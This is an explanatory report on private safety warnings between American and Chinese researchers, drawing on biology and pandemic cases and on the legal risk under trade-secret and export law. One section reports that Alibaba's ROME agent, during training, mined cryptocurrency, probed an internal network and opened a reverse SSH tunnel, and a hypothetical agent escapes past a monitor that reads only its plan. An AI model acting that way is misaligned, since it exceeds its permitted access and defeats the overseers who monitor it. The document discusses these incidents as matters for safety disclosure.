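A faculty member and an outside investigator reviewed the matter for Stanford after the president of He Jiankui's university accused Quake of helping with the experiment. The *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* (2019) said that the Stanford researchers had not taken part in the work and had no financial or organisational ties to it. It also said they had expressed serious concerns and, when He Jiankui ignored them, had urged him to follow proper scientific practice.

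The statement clears them of helping but doesn't address whether they should have told anyone else. Greely (2019), in *CRISPR'd Babies*, called this "a harder question" and listed several academics, including colleagues at Stanford, who had hints or direct knowledge and said nothing. The emails are milder than the university's summary suggests. Quake says he objected in person in 2016, but in his later emails he never told He Jiankui to stop, and in some he wished him luck.

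The case supports one part of the argument for personal ties, because He Jiankui told his old teachers things he hid from the public. But the trust that led him to confide in them also made them reluctant to expose him. The tester in the invented example, by contrast, would be reporting her own lab's mistake to a friend who had done nothing wrong. She would be betraying her employer's trust, which may be easier than informing on a former student but is more likely to get her fired.

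### Messages among doctors in Wuhan

Old classmates passed each other the first warnings about the coronavirus. On 30 December 2019 Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report on a patient with an unexplained pneumonia. She circled the words "SARS coronavirus" in red, the name of the virus that caused a deadly outbreak in 2003. When a medical school classmate asked about it, she sent a photo of the report, which had spread among the city's doctors by that night, according to ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower*.

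One of those doctors was Li Wenliang, an eye specialist. The same day, he told a WeChat group of doctors that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS from a seafood market. He asked them to keep the news quiet but to tell their families to take care. On 3 January police made him sign a statement that his messages were false. The China Project's *CCP report on death of Dr. Li Wenliang scapegoats Wuhan police* describes how an official inquiry later found that the police had acted improperly, and how they withdrew the reprimand after Li had died of COVID-19.

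Leaked messages also reached the top of the health system faster than official reports did. Wuhan's hospitals were supposed to report such cases directly to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Beijing, but they didn't. The CDC's director, George Gao, said he learned of the outbreak from talk on the internet, after two internal notices from Wuhan's health authorities leaked. Deccan Herald's *25 days that changed the world*, which republishes a New York Times investigation, says the first notice was on WeChat within 12 minutes. That night the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, ordered experts to go to Wuhan in the morning.

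The doctors' messages were imprecise, since the virus was a relative of SARS and not SARS, but they gave other doctors a reason to be careful and helped alert Beijing within a day. The messages did not lead the city government to warn the public. The government said there was an unusual pneumonia but denied that it might be contagious.

### George Gao and Robert Redfield

Robert Redfield, the director of the American CDC, heard about the outbreak on New Year's Eve, when his staff told him of 27 cases linked to a market. He knew Gao through an international network of virus laboratories and thought highly of him, so he contacted Gao directly. According to National Review, a book by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, says that Redfield emailed on 1 January, got no answer and telephoned later that day. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*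 says instead that Gao told Redfield of the outbreak on 3 January.

Two years later, Redfield told congressional investigators about the calls (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Interview of Robert Redfield*, 2022). He said his memory was imperfect, so the dates are approximate. At first, Gao said there was no evidence that people were infecting one another. But Redfield noticed from Gao's notes that the 27 cases included three clusters, such as members of one family, and he doubted that they had all caught the virus from the same animal.

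Redfield also asked how China was deciding whom to count. Gao said that a case was someone with an unexplained pneumonia who had been to the market. Redfield pointed out that under this rule every case would have a link to the market, and that American doctors had made the same mistake early in the AIDS epidemic, when they looked for the disease only in certain groups. He suggested looking at pneumonia patients elsewhere in Wuhan. A few days later, Gao called back to say that there were hundreds of cases with no connection to the market.

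Redfield put that call between 6 and 10 January. The Deccan Herald describes a call on 8 January, possibly the same one, in which Gao became emotional as he acknowledged that the virus was spreading between people. Its account comes from two people who had heard about the call from Redfield, so Gao's side is missing.

These calls are good evidence that it helps to ask someone you know. Redfield could bluntly question Gao's method as a fellow scientist, and Gao went back and checked. The American government had good reason to believe the virus was contagious about 12 days before China publicly confirmed it on 20 January. Redfield said he passed what he learned to the CDC staff who wrote regular reports for the health secretary's office and the National Security Council.

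But the friendship was not enough to get American experts into Wuhan. In the past, Redfield said, Gao would have just invited them. This time Gao wanted them to come but needed his superiors' approval, so he asked for a formal letter. Redfield sent it on 6 January, according to records obtained by American Oversight, a government transparency group. He then asked the health secretary, Alex Azar, to contact his Chinese counterpart, and eventually asked President Trump to raise it with President Xi. No invitation came, though Redfield did not recall a refusal.

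Neither Redfield nor Gao warned the public. On 6 January the American CDC advised travelers to Wuhan to avoid animals. Both directors faced political pressure at a tense point in the trade war. They ran government agencies, so their calls were partly official. An AI researcher with no government position would have had the same trouble getting permission, and could not have asked a president for help.

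American doctors had worked inside the Chinese CDC for years, but the United States withdrew the last of them in July 2019, which left it more dependent on this one friendship.

### Zhang Yongzhen's genome

Laboratories can use a virus's genome, its full genetic code, to design tests and vaccines. Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the new virus by 2 January, according to *Inside the WHO's early struggle to get coronavirus data from China*, an Associated Press investigation published by CBS News. But the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and have four state laboratories confirm the result.

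Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, received a sample on the afternoon of 3 January and had the complete genome by 2 a.m. on 5 January. In TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*, he says he submitted it that day to GenBank, an American public database. GenBank can take days or weeks to check a submission, so the genome did not appear. His centre also warned health officials in Beijing that the virus was probably infectious and recommended precautions in public places. On 8 January he repeated the advice to officials over dinner in Wuhan.

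On 11 January Zhang was on a plane in Shanghai, about to take off for Beijing, when his research partner Edward Holmes called from the University of Sydney. Holmes pointed to the rising number of cases and asked for permission to release the genome. Zhang asked for a minute to think, then agreed. Holmes posted the announcement, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), on a website for virus researchers on behalf of Zhang's team. The post is dated 10 January, probably because of the time difference. When Zhang landed a couple of hours later, his phone was full of messages.

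Three Chinese state institutions published their own genomes the next day. One was Shi's institute, which had held back its result for ten days. The release also mattered to scientists in Bangkok, who had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese genome to compare it with.

Holmes urged Zhang to publish and gave him a way to do so while Zhang was on a plane, but he gave him no new information. Both knew that publishing might anger the authorities, and officials soon arrived at Zhang's laboratory to demand an explanation. They ordered the laboratory to undergo "rectification", though Zhang denies reports that it closed for long.

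The genome didn't show how fast the virus was spreading. The government confirmed that only on 20 January and closed off Wuhan three days later. In one study, researchers in China, Britain and the United States estimated that acting a week earlier would have cut China's cases by 66%, and three weeks earlier by 95%. The personal contacts may have saved days on tests and vaccines, but there is no record that they brought the lockdown forward.

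### Where each warning stopped

For a warning to work, someone who knows of the danger must feel free to speak, and the warning must reach someone who believes it and can act on it.

| Warning | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists about He Jiankui | They knew, but told nobody in authority | Confidentiality, a fake ethics approval and no obvious person to tell |
| Wuhan doctors to one another | Colleagues believed it and could protect themselves | Police punished Li, and the city would not warn the public |
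| Gao to Redfield | Redfield believed it and told his government | He needed Beijing's permission to send a team |
| Zhang to Holmes | It passed every step | Nothing, though officials investigated Zhang's laboratory |

In the earlier cases, people usually knew enough to give a warning, although secrecy at AI labs makes this the hardest step for AI. Dozens of people knew about the gene editing, and several laboratories had the virus's genome. Disbelief was less of an obstacle than it might have been. Redfield suspected that the virus was contagious sooner than Gao did, and the experts Quake consulted believed him at once. The trouble was that those experts were not surprised, since people who see an event as inevitable have little reason to report it.

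Zhang's warning succeeded partly because Holmes needed little power to act on it. He only had to post a file, he lived outside the reach of Chinese officials, and other laboratories could use the genome without trusting him. The other warnings needed an institution to do something it had reason to avoid, such as halting a trial, admitting foreign experts or alarming a city of 11 million people. This fits the earlier point that a request to check a log server is more likely to succeed than a request to delay a release.

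The comparison with AI is imperfect. Publishing a genome mainly helps people trying to stop a virus, whereas publishing the code an agent used to escape could also help attackers. AI companies may also expect to lose their lead by warning a foreign rival, a concern no company had about sharing news of the pneumonia in Wuhan. On the other hand, an AI lab can often repair its own monitor without asking a government. Gao and Redfield also corrected a serious mistake within days, without the years that Pugwash's scientists had to persuade one another.

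### An AI warning in a published paper

No private safety warning between an American AI developer and a Chinese one has become widely known, so AI has no case like Quake's emails or Redfield's testimony from which to judge how such a message would fare. The best-known warning from a Chinese lab reached Americans in a research paper.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. During training, the firewall on Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of security violations coming from the team's servers. These included attempts to probe the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team at first suspected a badly configured server or an outside hacker.

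The violations recurred at irregular times. The researchers compared the firewall's records with their training logs and found that the strange traffic occurred when the agent was running code. It had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside computer in. It had not been told to do either, and it did not need to do them to finish its tasks.

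In response, the team built practice tasks with hidden security traps, and examples of how to handle them safely, to use in further training. Axios reported the story to a wide American audience on 7 March in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

The paper serves much the same purpose as the tester's message about her monitor would. It reports that an agent got past the limits of its test environment and that the training results gave no sign of it. It also explains how other labs can check for the same problem by matching firewall alerts to the agent's actions, which any lab could try in an afternoon. No employee had to risk a job to send the warning, and no recipient had to explain its source to a manager. OpenAI's public account of the attack on Hugging Face had the same advantages for Chinese labs.

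The account of the mining takes up a few paragraphs in the training-data part of a long technical paper, where a busy engineer could easily miss it. A friend could send the link and point out the page without giving away a secret. Readers may also have questions that the paper doesn't answer. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately replied to Axios, but a former classmate might get an answer from one of the researchers.

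Developers also choose what to publish. Alibaba's team could present its accident together with a remedy, as a respectable research paper. OpenAI had less choice about disclosure after its models attacked Hugging Face. If an agent escapes for an hour, harms nobody and leaves unanswered questions, the lab has much less reason to disclose it. Private warnings would be most useful for accidents like this, which outsiders are least likely to hear about.

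### Why successful warnings stay hidden

If the tester's message worked, her friend's lab would repair its monitor and no accident would follow. Nobody would investigate, and both friends would have good reasons to delete their messages.

The biology cases became public because something had gone badly wrong. Reporters obtained Mello's emails through a public-records request to his state university in Massachusetts. Quake handed over his correspondence to defend himself while under investigation. Redfield spoke about Gao because Congress was examining a pandemic. An AI company doesn't have to answer public-records requests, and its employees are unlikely to volunteer that they discussed an unreleased model with someone in Beijing. If Quake had talked He Jiankui out of the experiment in August 2016, their conversation would probably have stayed private too.

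Suppose friends sent 20 warnings between American and Chinese labs and half of them worked. If each failure had a 50% chance of becoming public and each success had a 5% chance, people would know of about five failures, and there would be a 60% chance that they knew of no successes. In that case, they might conclude that such warnings never work.

The lack of a famous case is weak evidence either way, because there would be no public record whether warnings were kept private or never sent. The researchers themselves could say more. An anonymous survey could ask them whether a friend in the other country had ever told them about a safety problem before it was public, and whether they had changed anything as a result. It would need to promise them real protection, since answering yes could amount to confessing that a friend had broken an employer's rules.

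## What American law allows and the Google trade-secrets case

A private warning that breaks an employer's rules may or may not be a crime, depending on what it contains, who receives it and what the sender meant it to do. Congress wrote the relevant laws with theft in mind, and no American court is known to have ruled on a safety warning between friends at rival AI labs. An engineer who wanted to send one would have to guess how the law applies from cases about other conduct. The best-known AI case concerns a man who copied Google's files and started a company in China.

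### The two trade-secret crimes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the crimes of ordinary trade-secret theft (section 1832) and economic espionage (section 1831). The charges in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, closely follow the wording of both sections.

| What prosecutors must prove | Section 1832: theft | Section 1831: economic espionage |
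|---|---|---|
| The defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received a trade secret without permission | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically | Yes | No |
| The defendant intended or knew that the owner would suffer harm | Yes | No |
| The defendant intended or knew that a foreign government, or a body it controls or sponsors, would benefit | No | Yes |
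| Longest prison sentence for each count | 10 years | 15 years |

Under both sections, copying a trade secret can be a crime even if nobody else ever sees the copy. The Act also covers intangible information, so a fact that an engineer knows can be a trade secret even if it is not in a document.

The tester in the invented example wants to prevent an accident, not to make anyone richer, which seems a good defence to a charge under section 1832. But a prosecutor could answer that she was helping a competitor avoid an expensive failure and knew her own lab would lose by it. A jury would have to decide what she intended and knew.

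Section 1831 carries the longer sentence, but in one respect it covers a well-meant warning more easily, because prosecutors need not prove that a researcher wanted to enrich anyone or knew she was harming her employer. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese tech* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard Ding's case in San Francisco, interpreted the section broadly. He held that the benefit to a foreign government could be reputational, strategic or tactical, that the government need not have sponsored the theft, and that the thief need not have handed anything over.

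Chhabria also said that the benefit has to go to the Chinese government, and that helping "solely China as a country" is not enough. That seems to mean that wanting to protect the Chinese public from a dangerous agent would not make the tester guilty of economic espionage. But a message to someone at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory would be easier to prosecute under section 1831 than the same message to someone at a private start-up.

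### What an employment contract forbids

A lab can punish an employee without involving a prosecutor. According to the indictment, every Google employee promises to hold confidential information "in strict confidence" and not to use it "for any purpose other than for the benefit of Google". Under terms like these, the tester would probably be in breach even if she only hinted at the accident by asking her friend about his log server, because she would be using something she learned at work to help another company.

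Her lab could dismiss her and sue her for breaking the contract. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the lab could also sue her in federal court if the message contained a trade secret. It would have to show that she disclosed the secret without consent and had reason to know of her duty to keep it. It would not have to show that she meant to benefit anyone, so her good intentions would help her much less than in a criminal trial.

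However, she is free to use her general skill. Any competent security engineer might tell a friend to check what a log server can connect to, and no lab owns that advice. But if she gave it a week after her own agent escaped through a log server, she would have difficulty persuading a court that it came from her general skill.

### Whom a whistleblower may tell

The 2016 act also added an immunity for whistleblowers, section 1833(b) of the same part of the criminal code. People can't be prosecuted or sued under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity also covers secrets included in court filings made under seal.

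That list includes neither a Chinese regulator nor a friend at a Chinese lab. The immunity also covers only reports of suspected legal violations, and an AI accident can be dangerous without being illegal. The tester could reasonably suspect a violation of hacking law if her agent broke into a stranger's server, but she might struggle to name a law that anyone had broken if it only got online from her lab's own machines.

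It is also unclear how far the immunity covers collecting the evidence. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee took files from an insurance company and gave them to his lawyer. The federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's lawsuit at the outset because it could not yet tell whether he met the conditions for immunity.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, further protects some AI workers. Developers may not retaliate against these workers for making certain reports or use contracts to prevent those reports. The law has three important limits.

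It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the tester but not the engineer who maintains the log server. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's rules or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An escape that lasted an hour and harmed nobody would be hard to describe that way, unless it showed that something much worse was likely.

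Finally, SB 53 protects only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect a report to an engineer at a rival company, even if both companies are in San Francisco.

American law therefore largely treats warnings as a matter for governments. It protects an employee who reports a danger to an official but does not require the official to tell anyone in China. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the office may pass the reports to the federal government. Any decision to use the incident channel would come after that.

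### When information is an export

A message to Beijing can also break export law. The Commerce Department's rules cover some technical information as well as goods, and emailing that information abroad is an export. Sharing it with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as one. The maximum sentence for a wilful violation is 20 years in prison, longer than the maximum for economic espionage.

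The rules exclude published information, which is anything the public can get and is free to pass on, for example from a website, a library or an open conference. They also exclude the results of basic research that the researchers intend and are free to publish. An American engineer can therefore send a friend the ROME paper or OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face. A lab's confidential internal test is not exempt just because the lab could have published it.

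Most of what the tester knows about her monitor is probably not on the list of controlled technology, but the way her agent broke out might be. The rules control technology for developing "intrusion software", which evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections and then takes data or changes how a program runs. They exempt information sent to people responsible for fixing a vulnerability or coordinating the repair, if it is sent for that purpose. The programmers who maintain the log-server software would qualify wherever they lived. Her friend, who prepares training data, probably would not, though a colleague of his who maintains the company's servers might.

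The law also depends on which company receives the information. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, including ordinary technology that other Chinese firms can receive freely. It added Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, in January 2025. The same unpublished advice about repairing a monitor could be legal to send to one Chinese lab and illegal to send to another without a licence, and few people writing to an old classmate would think to check the list.

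### The four messages under these laws

The table applies the rules to the four messages the tester might send. It assumes that her contract is like Google's and that her friend works for a private Chinese lab that is not on the Entity List. The judgements are inferences from the statutes, since courts have not decided any of these questions.

| Message | Is it a crime? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent got out on Tuesday, and the lab stopped it within an hour | Probably not | A competitor could not easily make money from knowing this |
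| The new model found a flaw and got online in 6 runs out of 40 | Risky | The figures show a competitor how good an unreleased model is |
| The monitor missed the escape because it reads only the agent's written plan | Risky | This reveals how a safeguard works and how to get past it |
| The instructions, tools and code | Probably, if she knows what they are worth to a rival | The friend's lab could use them to build better agents, and sending them might need an export licence |

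All four would break the contract.

The first message might embarrass her lab or hurt its share price, but that does not make it a trade secret. Her friend's company could hardly improve a product by learning that something had gone wrong at another lab. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if she added what the agent was for or when the lab planned to release it.

The second and third messages are difficult because each contains both commercially valuable information and information a safety engineer needs. Hearing about the monitor could save a rival a few weeks of work. Prosecutors would still have to prove under section 1832 that she intended to give someone an economic benefit. That would be hard if all her messages were about preventing accidents, but much easier if she had also asked her friend about jobs at his company.

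The fourth message is the one she should assume is criminal. The tools have obvious uses besides safety, and they would be files from her employer's computers, a kind of evidence prosecutors are used to presenting. She might believe the message was necessary because her friend's manager wanted proof, and a jury might accept that.

She might not be safe even if the secret turned out to be worthless. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), a federal appeals court held that someone who believed information was a trade secret can be guilty of attempting or conspiring to steal it, even if the government doesn't prove that it was one. Her friend could also be at risk, because receiving a trade secret is a crime if the recipient knows that someone took it without permission. Chinese secrecy law would govern a message that a tester in Beijing sent the other way.

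Her employer could remove most of this danger by approving the message, since both trade-secret crimes apply only if she acted without authorisation. Its consent would not, however, replace an export licence.

### What Linwei Ding copied

Ding moved from China to California at 23, took a master's degree at the University of Southern California and worked for two chip-design companies before joining Google in 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. According to The Wire China's account of his trial, he took notes on everything from chip networks to a self-help book, and began talking to a recruiter in China about a year after he started at Google. The recruiter introduced him to six Chinese companies without much success.

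In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. On 21 May he began uploading Google's confidential information to a personal account. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. This removed details such as authors' names, which Google's security software used to detect leaks. By spring 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,200 documents, totalling over 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said that 105 of them contained trade secrets about Google's AI chips, the machines that hold the chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

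Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer in June 2022, at about $14,800 a month. That August, Yuan asked him to tell the company's engineers about an internal Google library, including whether it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential after they left the job.

Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme run by Lu Qi, who once ran Microsoft's search engine. Prosecutors said that Ding gave a Google vice-president as a reference, using a fake email account that he controlled, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus was due to call. The programme accepted him, and in November he asked investors from a stage in Beijing to back a copy of Google's computing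 platform. The indictment quotes a company document: "We just need to replicate and upgrade it."

Google knew none of this. While Ding was in China, an intern scanned Ding's badge at the California office so that he seemed to be at work. In early December Google's security staff noticed some uploads and questioned him by video. He told them he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. Three weeks later someone told Google about the presentation.

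On 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, FBI agents broke down his front door. They arrested him that March, and he initially faced four counts of trade-secret theft. A new indictment in February 2025 raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage.

### The verdict and the judge's reasons

Ding's lawyers said he had kept personal notes to remember his work, and that many Silicon Valley engineers plan a company before they resign. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or opened the notes after uploading them. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took less than three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. But according to a defence motion reported in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial in US trade secret* (2026), the jury found 97 of 112 alleged trade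 secrets unproven.

Chhabria let the theft convictions stand in June. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The espionage counts were different, mainly because of the dates.

The uploads that prosecutors charged as theft had ended by spring 2023. Their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn, when he met a state-owned company in Shanghai, visited a government technology zone in Chongqing and applied to a Shanghai talent programme. A thief commits economic espionage only if he has the required intent or knowledge at the time of the theft. Prosecutors argued that Ding had probably planned this all along. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets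 case* reports that Chhabria told them it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

The prosecutors also argued that Ding stole the files a second time in December 2023, when he downloaded them from his personal account to his own laptop. He was clearly courting state bodies by then, so a theft on that date would have coincided with those efforts. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could count as stealing them again, and said the prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

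On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, overturning the Justice Department's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage less than seven months after the verdict. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial tied Ding's Chinese colleagues to China's government or showed that Ding meant to give it any secrets. He found that by the end of 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

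The acquittal leaves open the possibility that selling to the Chinese state can be espionage. In 2025 Chhabria had allowed the charges to go to trial partly because Zhisuan planned to sell its services to public universities and city governments. A thief who already planned to sell to such customers at the first upload might still be guilty.

### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the same prison term and restitution but a fine of $25,000.

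The missing day may matter to Ding, who is not an American citizen. Immigration law treats a theft offence with a sentence of at least a year as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to fight. It is not clear whether Chhabria had this in mind.

The theft counts alone carried up to ten years each. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and argued that Google had lost nothing, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They also pointed to the judge's finding that he had never used the documents to build a product. By comparison, the US Department of Justice reported a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who admitted a single count of theft. Gong had transferred more than 3,600 files, and the secrets concerned technology for detecting missile launches. Ding's one-year prison sentence is short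 for a case that officials had presented as a threat to national security.

The government continued to treat the case as a matter of foreign policy. On 19 October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four MiraclePlus businesses under a law against foreign organisations that take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions do not freeze all their assets. China objected strongly.

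MiraclePlus had invested in Zhisuan for a 7% share. Prosecutors had said that Ding deceived both MiraclePlus and Google, so MiraclePlus's punishment is a warning to anyone in China who deals with an American engineer without asking where the engineer's knowledge came from. Lu Qi might otherwise be a good contact, because he has worked at a large American company and knows many Chinese founders.

Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal of this kind, but they would have to persuade a higher court that a reasonable jury could have convicted him on the evidence.

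### How an engineer would read the case

Ding did almost nothing that the tester would do. He took thousands of pages about chips and data centres, lied to his employer about it and offered investors a copy of Google's platform. There was no accident, and he was not trying to make anyone safer. The case is good evidence that engineers can steal AI secrets for a Chinese start-up and that Google was slow to notice. It is nearly useless as evidence about warnings, because no judge had to consider one.

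The Google case might offer some reassurance. The prosecutor, Casey Boome, told the jury that it was not a crime "to want to help China succeed". Chhabria refused to treat a private Chinese company as the Chinese government, and a tester whose friend works at a private Chinese lab could rely on the same distinction.

Few engineers will read the rulings that closely, however, and those who do will also find reasons to worry. A jury took only an afternoon to convict Ding of spying for China, on evidence that the judge later found insufficient. By the time Ding won on those counts, he had spent more than two years as a defendant, including nearly seven months as a convicted spy. In April 2025, Chhabria had said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. That remark could alarm researchers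 born in China even if they think Ding is guilty.

His lawyers told the jury that a person can be a bad employee without being a criminal, but the jury convicted him. The tester would face a similar risk. If she warned her friend, her lab would certainly consider her a bad employee, and she could not know in advance whether a prosecutor would consider her a criminal too. If she asked a lawyer, the safe advice would be to say nothing to her friend and take the matter to her manager or the attorney general. The warning might then reach China weeks later or not at all.

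The case could also change how she prepares to make a lawful report. Suppose she worries that her lab will play down the escape, so she saves the logs to a personal account in case an official asks for them. Her reasons would be nothing like Ding's, but in the lab's security records, saving the logs would look much like his first step on 21 May 2022.

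## How American prosecutions, visa rules and company policies affect contact

Linwei Ding's prosecution was one of many. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, under which it charged university scientists as well as spies. These cases made many researchers wary of contact with China, and visa rules and AI companies' policies have since given them more reasons for caution. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful contact or work because they fear investigation or punishment.

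Frightened researchers may leave the United States, stay but drop their Chinese collaborators, or stop speaking openly with friends in China. Only the last of these directly stops a warning, and it is the hardest to measure because unsent messages leave no record. Studies of papers, grants and careers can show how many people leave or drop their collaborators.

### What the China Initiative did

The Justice Department's China Initiative began in November 2018. The department's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2020) lists its goals, which included speeding up trade-secret cases and enforcing the law on unregistered foreign agents. Prosecutors were also to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in universities, laboratories and defence companies whom China might use to get technology.

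The same document lists the cases up to July 2020, and they vary widely. A judge convicted Hao Zhang, a Chinese citizen, of economic espionage. A scientist received two years in prison for stealing secrets worth more than $1 billion from an oil company. Prosecutors accused a cancer researcher of trying to smuggle 21 vials of biological material out of Boston's airport. The list also includes many professors accused of hiding a Chinese job or Chinese money from a university, a grant agency or the tax authorities. Most faced charges of fraud, false statements or tax offences, and some pleaded guilty.

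*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were under open investigation and that two dozen of them faced criminal charges. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, the former head of Harvard's chemistry department, of lying about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped several other cases before trial.

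Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's National Security Division, ended the programme in February 2022 after a three-month review. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that grouping all these cases under one name had helped create a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to conduct involving China or viewed people with family ties there differently. Universities had also told him that the grant cases were frightening scientists.

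Olsen nevertheless defended his colleagues. He believed "genuine national security concerns" had driven their work, and said China's government "stands apart" from other hostile governments in the threat it poses. In 2020 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China nearly every ten hours, according to the USC US-China Institute.

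Olsen promised that his division would supervise future cases against academics and check for evidence of intent and a real link to national or economic security. Scientists who corrected their own forms would be less likely to face prosecution. A year later, the law firm Dechert found in *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative's "Death" May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* that the department was still pursuing Chinese espionage and trade-secret theft but had given up some of the more technical cases.

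That division was sensible, because the theft cases involved real losses, and an employee who steals an oil company's secrets has little in common with a professor who fills in a form incorrectly. But for more than three years the department had announced both kinds of case under the same heading, so a scientist reading the news could not easily tell which kind she should worry about.

### The case against Gang Chen

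Gang Chen is a Chinese-born American citizen, an expert on nanotechnology and a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT. Federal agents arrested him on 14 January 2021. Prosecutors said that when he applied for an Energy Department grant, he left out his Chinese affiliations, including work as an "overseas expert" at the request of China's consulate in New York. The indictment also said that his research group had received $19 million from a university in Shenzhen, according to the South China Morning Post's *US drops charges against Gang Chen*. Chen pleaded not guilty.

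Andrew Lelling, then the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, gave reporters an explanation of the charge that many scientists would accept. "It is not illegal to collaborate with foreign researchers," he said, according to Courthouse News, but it was illegal to lie about it.

The case failed because prosecutors could not show that Chen's omissions mattered. Leaving something off a grant application is a crime of this kind only if the omission is material, meaning it could have influenced the agency's decision. Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties* reports that, shortly before the dismissal, an Energy Department official told prosecutors the agency did not think Chen had been obliged to disclose the posts at the time. The official also said the agency did not think it would have refused him the grant if it had known about them.

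Prosecutors dropped all the charges against Chen on 20 January 2022. Rachael Rollins, who had replaced Lelling, presented the decision as a sign that her office kept testing its evidence (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins*, 2022). That is partly fair, but someone could have asked the Energy Department before the arrest. By the time the case ended, Chen's laboratory had closed and his research group had scattered.

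The charge against Chen would rarely fit someone at an AI company, because testers at private labs do not normally apply for federal grants. That might reassure lawyers, but other researchers mostly noticed that agents had arrested a famous professor over contacts that many of them also had.

### Leaving the country

Chen's arrest led to the founding of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a non-profit group. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities on the forum's behalf between December 2021 and March 2022, and published the results in the journal PNAS in 2023. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academics in the United States and 42% were afraid to conduct research. Although 61% had thought about leaving the country, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

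These figures are probably too high, because the survey did not use a random sample and frightened people had more reason to respond. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, though two similar surveys gave consistent results. The answers also reflect more than the China Initiative, since 83% of respondents had experienced insults outside work in the previous year.

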